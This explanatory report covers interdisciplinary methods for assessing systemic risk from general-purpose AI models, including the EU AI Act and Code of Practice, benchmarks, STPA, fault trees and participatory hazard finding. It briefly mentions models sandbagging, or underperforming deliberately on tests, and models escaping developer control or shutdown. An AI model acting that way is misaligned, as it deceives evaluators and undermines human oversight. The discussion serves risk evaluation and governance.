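# Interdisciplinary methods for assessing systemic risk from AI models

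## What systemic risk is and what tests of a model can show

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. The same model may power a chatbot, a programming assistant and a hospital's record-keeping software. Governments therefore worry about systemic risk from such models, meaning the risk of harm that can spread widely through a society, an economy or a chain of AI products. Examples would be an attack on a power grid that a model helped to plan, or a persuasion campaign aimed at a whole electorate.

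Most assessments of AI models are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Some are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are red-team exercises, in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. These tests describe the model, but large-scale harm also depends on who uses it, what defences they face and how tightly the affected institutions are connected. These are questions for criminology, economics, epidemiology and several other fields.

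### The legal meaning and the financial one

"Systemic risk" is an older term from finance, where it means the danger that one failure will cause others. For example, when a bank cannot repay its loans, its lenders run short of cash and sell assets to raise more. The sales push prices down, and banks that never dealt with the failed one can no longer cover their debts. The links between institutions matter more than the size of the original loss. Shareholders can absorb a very large loss at one bank, while a modest default at another can start a general run. Economists also use the term when many banks fail together because they hold the same bad asset.

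The EU's 2024 AI Act starts from the model instead. Article 3(65), in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies that build on the model, sell the results and use them.

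The two definitions describe different kinds of spread. In the financial definition, failure passes from one institution to the next. Under the Act, a model can affect many places at once through the products that contain it, without harm passing from one place to another. A model that gave a thousand unconnected criminals the same new ability could therefore meet the legal definition. A cascade of failures that began with an outdated model might not, because Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

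The Act comes closest to the financial sense in its preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 110* ends a long list of dangers with the possibility that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community. Independent experts appointed by the Commission have since written a voluntary code of practice under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's chapter on the most advanced models, lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, all from Article 3(65). It includes cascading only among six "contributing" characteristics, along with speed and irreversibility.

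Lawyers have found the definition hard to use. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Karathanasis objects to unclear and redundant wording, such as the use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact", which can leave readers unsure where the risk comes from and how far its effects must extend. The definition is also tied to the most advanced models, so as those models improve, an ability can drop out of the definition even though it is just as dangerous as before.

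In practice, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This is a cruder measure, because training computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

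### From a benchmark score to a claim about harm

In the Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Neither depends on the model alone. A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks, and it can exist for years without causing harm. Harm is the damage that occurs, for instance when a hospital turns patients away because its systems are down.

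Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 exercises in a cyber benchmark. Each exercise places the model in a practice network with a planted weakness, and the model solves it by retrieving a hidden string of text. A regulator wants to know whether releasing this model makes large-scale attacks on hospitals more likely. The regulator must make six inferences to get from the score to an answer.

To have construct validity, the exercises have to measure what people say they measure, which here is the ability to attack networks. Testers may overrate a model that has seen published solutions in its training data, or one that exploits a planted weakness well but is poor at working out whether a network has one. They will underrate a model if they give it few tools or little time, and the code of practice also warns of "sandbagging", where a model performs below its ability during a test. Psychometrics,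 the branch of psychology concerned with measuring abilities, has long dealt with similar problems in human examinations.

Then the result has to hold in a real network, which is larger and messier than the practice one and has staff monitoring it. A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the study, and here computer-security specialists should judge whether it does. The code requires model evaluations to have external validity, but its glossary ties the term to "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". An evaluation could fully meet that standard without showing how people use the model.

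Criminologists, terrorism researchers and intelligence analysts study who would use the ability. Skilled groups may gain little because they can already break into hospitals, while the people who would gain most may not want to. The terms of release also matter, because a model that anyone can download reaches people whom a service with vetted customers would turn away. The code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among its sources of risk, and benchmarks don't measure any of these.

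Willing attackers may still fail, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. A score for the model working alone doesn't measure this. The exercises also leave out some of what an attacker must do, such as choosing a target, negotiating a ransom and laundering the money. Researchers can measure uplift with methods from experimental psychology and human-factors research (the study of how people work with tools), and with controlled trials like those used in medicine.

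The next step is to assess defences, which depend on both technology and how organisations behave. Security engineers can judge whether a patch would stop the attack. Organisational researchers can study how soon a hospital installs the patch and who has the authority to disconnect a ward. Defenders can also use the same model to find and repair their own weaknesses, so a model that scores 60 could increase or reduce the number of successful attacks. For a biological hazard, public health specialists would do much of this work.

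The last inference is about how far the damage spreads. An attack on a company that keeps the records of two hundred hospitals causes a national emergency, rather than the local one that follows an attack on a single hospital. Harm becomes systemic, in the sense used in finance, when it spreads through dependencies like this one. Network scientists, economists and disaster researchers map these dependencies, but the benchmark provides no evidence about them.

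A hypothetical example illustrates how much the later links can matter. Suppose the model scores 60 out of 100 and raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2% per attempt. It then adds one successful attack a year if there are 100 attempts, and fifty if there are 5,000. Those fifty attacks stop fifty hospitals if each stops one hospital, but a thousand if each stops a different supplier to twenty hospitals. With the same score, the extra harm can therefore range from one hospital to a thousand.

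*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, that divides risk in a similar way, into the frequency of threat events, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. Of these three, the benchmark score helps measure only vulnerability, and only partly. Jackson and colleagues add that such frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable habits, so they do not cover AI systems that act as attackers or abilities that change quickly.

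The pathway to harm differs for other hazards. If people lose control of a model, there may be no attacker, so instead of asking who would use the ability, assessors would ask how the developer's staff supervise the model and whether they could shut it down. Assessing large-scale manipulation would involve psychologists and political scientists. In each case, the capability evaluation still covers the start of the pathway and little of the rest.

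Once each link has been assigned a discipline, the results still have to be combined. Multidisciplinary work presents them side by side, with a chapter on test scores, a chapter on criminal groups and a chapter on the cost of hospital closures. Interdisciplinary work combines them in one assessment, so that a finding in one field changes what people do in another. In the hospital case, the criminologists' account of the likely attacker would determine which tools and how much time the testers give the model. The success rate they measure would then go into the same estimate as the security engineers' data on patching. If the testers had assumed an attacker who works for months, but the criminologists described gangs that move on after a day, separate chapters could leave that conflict unresolved, whereas someone would have to resolve it to produce a joint estimate.

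### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for meeting the Act's duties. Providers need not sign it, and following it does not conclusively prove that they have complied with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

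Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include threats to economic security and public mental health, and the concentration of power. Only the four named risks, however, are certain to be fully analysed.

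That analysis has five elements. Providers gather information that does not depend on the particular model, such as incident records, market analyses and interviews with experts or lay people (Measure 3.1). They also evaluate the model (3.2), model the risk (3.3), estimate its probability and severity (3.4) and monitor the model after release (3.5). Any explanation of how a test score relates to harm would have to appear in the risk modelling, which the glossary describes as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. Measure 3.3 requires providers to build on the scenarios they have already developed and to take account of the information they have gathered.

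Providers must use at least "state-of-the-art" methods for this. The glossary defines the phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, but lists no risk modelling methods that qualify. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. They identify five research traditions that could contribute, including safety engineering from the nuclear and aerospace industries, but find none sufficient alone. Engineers can usually list in advance the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do this for a model that takes on almost any task in almost any setting.

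Leaving the method open makes sense because a method fixed in 2025 would become outdated, but it also gives the provider a lot of discretion. Under Measure 3.4, providers can give estimates in words as well as numbers, and one of the measure's examples is a risk score of "moderate".

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable focus more on the model. For each of the four named risks, providers must define tiers by model capabilities, and they "may additionally" use risk estimates. They must also consider the wider analysis when they make the decision, and justify how they use the tiers. A provider can still set the threshold entirely by what the model can do, but its justification must then cover every other step from capability to harm.

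The code is more definite about expertise. Teams that run model evaluations must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, to reach a "holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding". A doctorate or recognised publications relevant to the risk would indicate that someone qualifies, as would three years of work in a directly relevant field or the design of an established evaluation method. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and in most cases it also requires independent external evaluators. But Measures 3.3 and 3.4 set no equivalent qualifications for the people who model and estimate the risk, where expertise in criminology or economics would count most.

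The code uses the term "multi-disciplinary", which mostly fits because a provider could probably satisfy much of the text with separate expert contributions. Two provisions require more than this. The information gathered under Measure 3.1 must inform the design of the model evaluations, and testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant misusers at drawing out a model's abilities. To meet the second requirement, a provider needs some account of who those misusers are, so the study of attackers has to shape the technical test.

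### What technical tests do well, and a proposal built on them

Capability evaluations offer practical advantages that nothing else in the chain has. An automated benchmark can run in hours and needs no volunteers. Testers can run it before release, when there are no users to study, and repeat it on every new version. Outsiders with access can check the result. All testers use the same tasks and scoring rule, so the scores of different models are comparable.

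The code uses these properties in two ways. Between full assessments, providers run lighter, often automated evaluations at set points, such as after a given amount of training. Providers can also take a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The provider must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, and that the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially.

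Comparing two models' scores is easier to defend than treating one score as an absolute measure of risk. If both models reach the same people and meet the same defences, most of the later links between model and harm are the same for both, so a difference in scores can be strong evidence of a difference in risk. The comparison is weaker if the newer model has ten times as many users or comes with tools that the older one lacked.

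Low scores can also be more informative than high ones. If skilled testers with good tools cannot get a model through even the early steps of an attack, criminals probably cannot use it for that attack yet, even if they want to. A high score does not show whether anyone would try the attack or whether it would succeed. But a low score can mislead if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test. A low score also does not rule out risks that come from a model's wide use and require no unusual ability.

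According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities "should be strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability. Testing whether they are would require data on both harm and models.

Vanschoren (2025) addresses this weakness in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Vanschoren argues that high capability is not the same as high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The study is an outside expert's opinion, not the Commission's position, and it is based on the code's third draft. It proposes a "dual trigger" for deciding which models the law should treat as posing systemic risk. The evidence would come from both benchmarks of general capability and safety benchmarks, which test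 whether a model produces harmful output or behaves harmfully when prompted to.

Thorough safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren proposes doing it in tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo a cheap screen of general capabilities, including some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a threshold would then undergo targeted tests for biological, cyber and other specific risks. Models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would undergo these tests whatever their score. A multidisciplinary expert group would set the threshold, and the benchmarks would probably need revision every six months.

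The tiers could miss the kind of hidden danger that Vanschoren uses to argue for them, a model of middling general ability that nevertheless facilitates cyber or nuclear attacks. The opening screen checks for warning signs only in manipulation and loss of control. A middling model that is good at cyber-attacks could therefore fall below the threshold, show no warning signs in those two areas and never reach the test that would have exposed it, unless its provider intended it for a sensitive use. Adding a few easy-to-run cyber and biology questions to the screen would partly close this gap.

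Safety benchmarks are also new. Vanschoren calls the evaluation of manipulation and of loss of control early-stage, and notes that many safety datasets contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Better datasets would improve construct validity, but they would add little evidence about the later steps between a test result and actual harm. On AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models give unsafe answers to more than 10% of deliberately provocative prompts. This rate does not show how many people would send such prompts in earnest, how many could act on the answers, or who would stop them.

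Another study in the same collection examines reach, which is part of the question of spread. For the rest, Vanschoren recommends red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release, because fixed benchmarks miss unforeseen interactions and skilled adversaries can get around them. With red-teaming, testers see a wider range of model behaviour. Monitoring would begin to collect evidence on what users, attackers and defenders do, but only after they have access to the model.

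## Deciding what counts as harm and finding how it could arise

Testers can only measure a danger that someone has already thought of. Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant built on a general-purpose model. The assistant reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs, then suggests how urgently the patient needs treatment. The developer compares its suggestions with senior nurses' decisions in a thousand past cases and finds 95% agreement. Six months later, the nurses have stopped walking round the waiting room to check on people again, because the screen already ranks everyone. The test result was accurate, but nobody had thought to test whether the assistant would change the nurses' habits.

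*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of model evaluations in general. Testers start from a predetermined and limited set of harm scenarios, so they learn little about harms outside it. Some of the missing risks are "unknown knowns", which people understand in principle but existing tests don't cover. In the hospital example, an experienced nurse might have predicted the problem if asked.

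Assessors can also exclude a risk by the way they define harm. If the hospital counts only deaths, its analysis will leave out longer waits for patients who speak little English. A better search can find a missing pathway, but it can't settle whether long waits count as harm, because that is a question of values.

### Reviewing the literature

The easiest way to search for hazards is to read what other people have already found. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, using the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They searched three databases for documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "catastrophic risk" or "societal harm", and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly,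 and they kept 86.

From those 86 documents they drew 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk. Some are technical abilities, such as enhancing pathogens. Others are features of markets and people, such as dependence on a few providers and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too much).

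The breadth of this list is useful because the EU code of practice guarantees a full analysis of only four named risks. Those four overlap mainly with the list's categories of control, security, warfare and information. A provider that analysed only these risks could miss environmental damage or large-scale discrimination, both of which scholars already discuss.

The taxonomy is weaker evidence about which risks are real, because Uuk and colleagues describe what the literature contains without judging whether it is plausible. They based the categories on a rapid review, with more thorough coding to follow, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. Their search terms also favour authors who already think in terms of large-scale risk, so the search would probably miss a nursing study of staff who stopped rechecking patients unless it used one of the chosen phrases. They also excluded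 news reports, blogs and anything not in English, where some harms may first be reported.

Some of the categories are causes rather than harms. The "governance" category, for example, concerns how difficult AI is to regulate, so it belongs earlier in the pathway to harm. An assessor who gives severity scores to both governance and warfare would count some of the same damage twice.

In 2026 the journal *Patterns* published the AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues, a database and taxonomy that pools risks from earlier frameworks. Uuk is one of its authors and Slattery helped write the 2024 taxonomy, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) groups failures reported when people work with AI in healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields into six clusters, including misplaced trust, loss of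 skill and unclear accountability. It also covers teams of AI agents, in which one agent's error becomes the next one's input.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, recommend using such lists as checklists, because going through one makes an assessor much less likely to overlook a risk. They also warn that no list is exhaustive, including their own. The hospital can learn from a list that automation bias exists, but someone still has to work out how that bias would affect its waiting room.

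### Tracing pathways from the model to the harm

Engineers have methods for working this out. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power station, so they divide the system into four kinds of "aspect" instead:

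- **Capabilities** are the tasks it can do. The triage assistant can summarise notes and rank patients.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about a field, here emergency medicine.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act, such as access to patient records.
- **Impact domains** are the places where harm would occur, such as patients' health or the hospital as an institution.

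Each kind is divided into narrower groups and then into individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give examples of individual hazards but deliberately leave the list incomplete. Assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing, drawing on security catalogues, incident databases and experts in the field.

They then examine the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else constant and ask what could happen if one aspect reached its highest plausible level. For example, if the assistant could reorder the queue itself instead of suggesting a level to the nurse, it would be no better or worse at medicine, but a wrong ranking would take effect without anyone approving it. The hospital would learn that it should closely control this permission, even though the permission has nothing to do with the accuracy score.

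Competence-incompetence analysis distinguishes harm caused by a system's failures from harm caused by its successes. The assistant fails if it misreads "no chest pain" as chest pain. It causes harm by succeeding if it learns to predict exactly whom staff used to treat first, and those staff kept some groups waiting. The assistant would then score well on an accuracy test against past decisions. Success and failure can also combine, as when the assistant gives a wrong urgency level and writes a very convincing explanation for it.

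In interaction analysis, assessors consider the aspects in pairs. For example, summarising notes and writing to the patient's record may each be safe alone, but an assistant that does both can enter a mistake from a summary into the record and read it as fact at the next visit. Fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues advise against working through every larger group and instead rely on catalogues of known and imagined threats.

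The next step is to connect the hazards to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues break each risk pathway into six elements. The table applies them to the case of a patient who takes blood thinners and has hit her head.

| Element of the pathway | Triage example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can summarise the nurse's notes |
| Hazard close to the source | The summary leaves out the blood thinners |
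| Intermediate steps | The assistant suggests level 4, the nurse accepts it and the patient waits |
| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | The omission recurs with similar patients, so the errors accumulate |
| Hazard close to the harm | Nobody scans the patient's head in time |
| Terminal aspect, where the harm occurs | The patient's health: she suffers brain damage or dies |

Assessors can trace such a pathway in either direction. With forward chaining, they start from the summary and keep asking what could follow, often using an event tree. With backward chaining, they start from the harm and ask what must have happened before it, often using a fault tree. If they start from a death in the waiting room, they might find the missing blood thinners again, but they might also find that the assistant was offline that night and the staff had no paper procedure. Forward chaining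 from the assistant's abilities could easily miss the outage, because the assistant produced no output.

The method favours breadth over precision. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a first search, but the results depend heavily on what the assessors can imagine. Two teams could follow the same steps and produce different pathways, so each team should record what it rejected as well as what it kept.

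### Finding unsafe interactions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the observation that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give instructions, receive feedback and act on assumptions about the situation, and any of these can go wrong without a part breaking.

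The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to those losses. For the hospital, the loss is a death or lasting injury, and the dangerous state is a seriously ill patient waiting too long.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Hospital managers set staffing and procedures, the nurse decides the order of patients, and the assistant advises the nurse. Information returns through the nurse's observations, the assistant's screen and incident reports. The diagram can extend up to the health regulator.

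In the third step, the analysts take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts for this. Applied to the nurse's job of rechecking people in the waiting room, they give:

- The nurse does not recheck a patient who is getting worse.
- The nurse rechecks a stable patient while a sicker one waits for a first examination.
- The nurse rechecks a patient too late, after a collapse.
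- The nurse stops a recheck too soon, before taking a second blood pressure reading.

The last step is to explain why each of these might happen. Perhaps the nurse believes that the assistant updates its urgency levels whenever a patient's readings change, but it assesses each patient only on arrival. The screen shows the urgency level but not when it was assigned, so nothing corrects this belief. The assistant meets its specification and the nurse follows the procedure, yet a patient deteriorates unnoticed, a problem the accuracy test missed.

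The hospital could show the age of each urgency level and sound an alert after 30 minutes, but it should then repeat the analysis. Ahmed and colleagues describe how too many warnings lead clinical staff to ignore the important ones. They also describe how detailed explanations meant to help clinicians judge an AI system's advice instead overload them and make them more likely to accept it. Their work synthesizes earlier studies, and their account of how these failures interact still needs testing. The hospital can use their work to identify problems to look for, but not to estimate how often those problems would occur.

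Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others did and many more, often involving software. In some cases, they write, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These results are strong, but they come from the method's advocates and from engineered systems with clear boundaries.

General-purpose models rarely have such boundaries. The hospital can draw its control structure in an afternoon, but the company that makes the underlying model may have thousands of customers, each with a different control structure. The company could use Wisakanto and colleagues' broader method to identify the most worrying uses, then apply STPA to those. It could also apply STPA to its own organisation, for example to check whether staff who see a warning sign have the authority to stop a release.

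### Asking specialists and the people affected

Both engineering methods depend on what the participants know. An emergency nurse knows that blood thinners make a minor head injury dangerous. A patient may know that people walk out when they see later arrivals go in first. The hospital's records might show this only as a shorter queue. Developers could discover either fact, but only if they knew to look for it.

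Developers and the public appear to have different priorities. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the United States, along with 175 AI practitioners. On average, the practitioners rated values such as fairness and privacy as less important than the public did, and they prioritized a different set of values. The survey covered values rather than hazards, so it supports the view that developers would weigh a list of risks differently, but gives less evidence about whether they would leave risks off the list.

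Participatory methods try to draw out what affected people know. In a Futures Wheel, for example, a group writes a technology in the middle of a page and lists its immediate consequences in a ring around it. They then ask what would follow from each consequence, write the answers in a second ring, and repeat the step for a third. Participants don't need technical training, and filling in the later rings makes them think about indirect effects.

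Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested whether AI could help with such sessions. Their tool starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks a language model who else affects the system or is affected by it. It repeats the question for each new role. AI agents then play these roles and pass lists of risks to one another through a network in which most links join closely related roles and a few join distant ones. The tool can rank the risks by "betweenness", which favours those raised by agents that connect otherwise separate groups.

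The researchers first tried the tool on companion chatbots. For comparison, they used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in eight workshops. Five outside experts rated the novelty of the risks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale. The network's risks scored about 1.1 points higher than those from a single language model and 0.5 points higher than those from a group of agents without a network structure.

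These scores need some caution because the researchers evaluated only risks that matched something the practitioners had already said, so a risk that nobody in the workshops had thought of could not raise the score. The AI systems matched 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, missing more than half. The experts rated users' overreliance on the chatbot as one of the most novel risks, but Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had already documented it.

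The second experiment is more relevant to participation. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams on a Futures Wheel. Five teams began with a report of risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six with the same number of risks from the AI network. The teams given the network's risks listed an average of 21.1 risks each, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the difference came entirely from the indirect consequences in the wheel's outer rings. The teams given the network's risks found more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4), but slightly fewer concerning privacy and security (1.0 against 1.5).

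This suggests that the starting list shapes what people find, and that a list from practitioners can keep them close to familiar problems. But the experiment covered only 11 teams and a single product, and the researchers counted and sorted the teams' risks without establishing how many were plausible or serious. Every team consisted of users, so the experiment also doesn't compare users with developers directly. Zhou and colleagues say the tool should be used to prepare for human participation, never to replace it, because simulated patients or parents may be stereotypes. They add that nobody should give its output to a regulator as evidence of what affected people think.

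### Which harms count and how much risk is tolerable

Once assessors have a list of pathways, someone has to decide which outcomes matter. The law settles part of this. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk includes damage to fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination can count even if nobody is injured. The definition does not mention animals, although harms to non-humans are one of the 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues found in the literature.

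The next decision is how to weigh the harms that count. Suppose the triage assistant reduces deaths in the waiting room from ten a year to seven. Patients who speak little English accounted for one of the ten deaths and now account for three of the seven. Statisticians can report both changes, but whether three fewer deaths overall justify two more in an already disadvantaged group is a question of fairness. People who accept the same figures can disagree about the answer.

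Someone must also decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it combines technical and moral judgement. They argue that the safety team and its managers should not make the moral judgement alone, and should investigate what society finds acceptable. General-purpose AI has no approved standard in which engineers can look up a limit, as they often can in older industries. In aviation, for example, some standards require the probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

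California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

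The Californian legislature's threshold of 50 is a value judgement, and no experiment could show that it is the right number. The definition makes other value judgements too. It counts a serious injury as much as a death, and it includes property damage but not damage to an election. Because it covers only a "single incident", it excludes a fault that kills two patients in each of a hundred hospitals over a year, unless someone could show that this was one event. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and more like climate change than a sudden accident, so much of what they describe would fall outside the Californian definition.

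The number also sets a level of severity but not a tolerable probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave both in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a major industrial activity, it proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. It also set the limit for an individual's yearly risk of death at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The tenfold difference reflects a moral view about consent and benefit, which anyone can dispute because the regulator published it. A developer's score of "moderate" may contain similar judgements, but outsiders cannot easily see them.

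Official ethics bodies can help make these judgements explicit. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, called for wide-ranging public deliberation on AI (TU Delft, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In November 2026, it issued a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The statement recommends letting lower-risk applications move faster, with stronger testing and human oversight for those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Reversibility is useful to consider alongside casualties and financial losses, because some small mistakes are harder to undo than some larger ones. The statement is advice from appointed experts, so it does not replace the public deliberation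 that the ethics group called for in 2018.

Critics object that broad participation is too slow for this field. A public consultation can take a year, by which time developers may have released several new models. Zhou and colleagues, who favour participation, accept that it takes a lot of resources and that assembling a representative group is often infeasible. Participation also attracts lobbying. AI companies can pay staff to attend every meeting and comment on every draft, while a patients' group may depend on one volunteer. The outcome could then reflect the companies' preferences while appearing to have public approval.

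The objection that consultation is too slow applies mostly to consulting the public about each model. Values change more slowly than models, so a public body could decide every few years which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, and assessors could apply those decisions to each release. Assessors would still need to ask specialists and affected people about new hazards, but a few days of interviews can be enough to find someone with first-hand knowledge, such as a nurse who knows what happens in the waiting room.

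Lobbying is harder to prevent, but excluding the public does not remove it. If a few officials and company managers decide in private, lobbyists have fewer people to persuade and outsiders are less likely to notice. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing participants by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, and paying them for their time, so that a company cannot fill the meeting with its own supporters. Companies could still influence the briefing material and the choice of expert witnesses, so organisers should publish both and let opposing groups comment on them before the participants meet.

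## Calculating expected harm with a causal risk model

A limit such as Britain's, of one accident killing 50 or more people in 5,000 years, is useful only if someone can estimate how often such accidents would happen. Neither a list of pathways nor a test score gives that frequency. A risk model is a causal description of how a hazard leads to harm, usually with a probability for each step and a size for the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to such a model rather than its output. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, think assessors should describe the pathways and estimate the probabilities together, because otherwise they tend to put numbers on whatever they already have data for, which may not be the steps that matter most.

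### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Assessors who use a fault tree to trace a harm back to its causes can also use it to calculate the harm's probability. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely it is to lose access to its patient records in a given month. This happens if the main system goes down and the backup fails, so the tree joins those events with an AND gate. The main system can go down because of a cyber-attack or a faulty software update, so the tree joins those causes with an OR gate.

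In an invented example, an attack brings down the main system in 1% of months and a faulty update does so in 2%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given month is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. The backup fails 10% of the time, so the chance of losing the records is 2.98% × 10%, or about 0.3% a month.

An event tree runs the other way, from a first event through a series of branches. The hospital could start with the main system going down, then ask whether the backup works and, if not, whether staff can manage on paper. If the backup fails one time in ten and the paper procedure fails one time in five, 2% of breakdowns leave the staff unable to treat patients safely. The other branches end in a short delay or a day of slower work on paper, and the hospital can assign each a probability and a level of harm. Nuclear engineers have combined the two kinds of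 tree on a large scale since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Trees work less well when one cause affects several branches. If everyone who attacks the main system also disables the backup, the chance of losing the records rises to about 1.2% a month, four times the earlier answer. Neither system fails much more often than before, so an analyst who multiplied the two failure rates would miss the increase.

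A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, can include the shared cause. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Here, arrows would run from "attack" to both the main system and the backup. The hospital can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. When the main system goes down, the chance that an attack is responsible is about 34%. If staff then find that the backup has also failed, the chance rises to 83%, because a faulty update would usually have left the backup working. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose own method for tracing pathways does not calculate precise probabilities, consider Bayesian networks particularly promising for pathways that overlap.

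### From probabilities to expected harm

Once a risk model gives the probability that an attempt succeeds, the expected annual harm follows from one multiplication:

*expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × average harm per success*

With 200 attempts a year, a 5% chance that each succeeds and $1 million of harm per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. This is an average over many hypothetical years. A 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss has the same expected harm, but a government could reasonably fear it much more than a steady loss of $10 million a year. A risk model should therefore also include the probability that harm exceeds a chosen amount.

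The probability of success is usually the hardest term to estimate, because most attacks and accidents require several steps. In a hypothetical attack, four steps must all succeed, each with probability 0.5, or 0.6 if the attacker uses AI. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each successful attack causes $2 million of damage. The expected annual damage depends on whether the steps are independent.

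| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Annual harm without AI | Annual harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 6.25% | 12.96% | 2.07 | $12.5 million | $25.9 million |
| Steps succeed or fail together | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | $100 million | $120 million |

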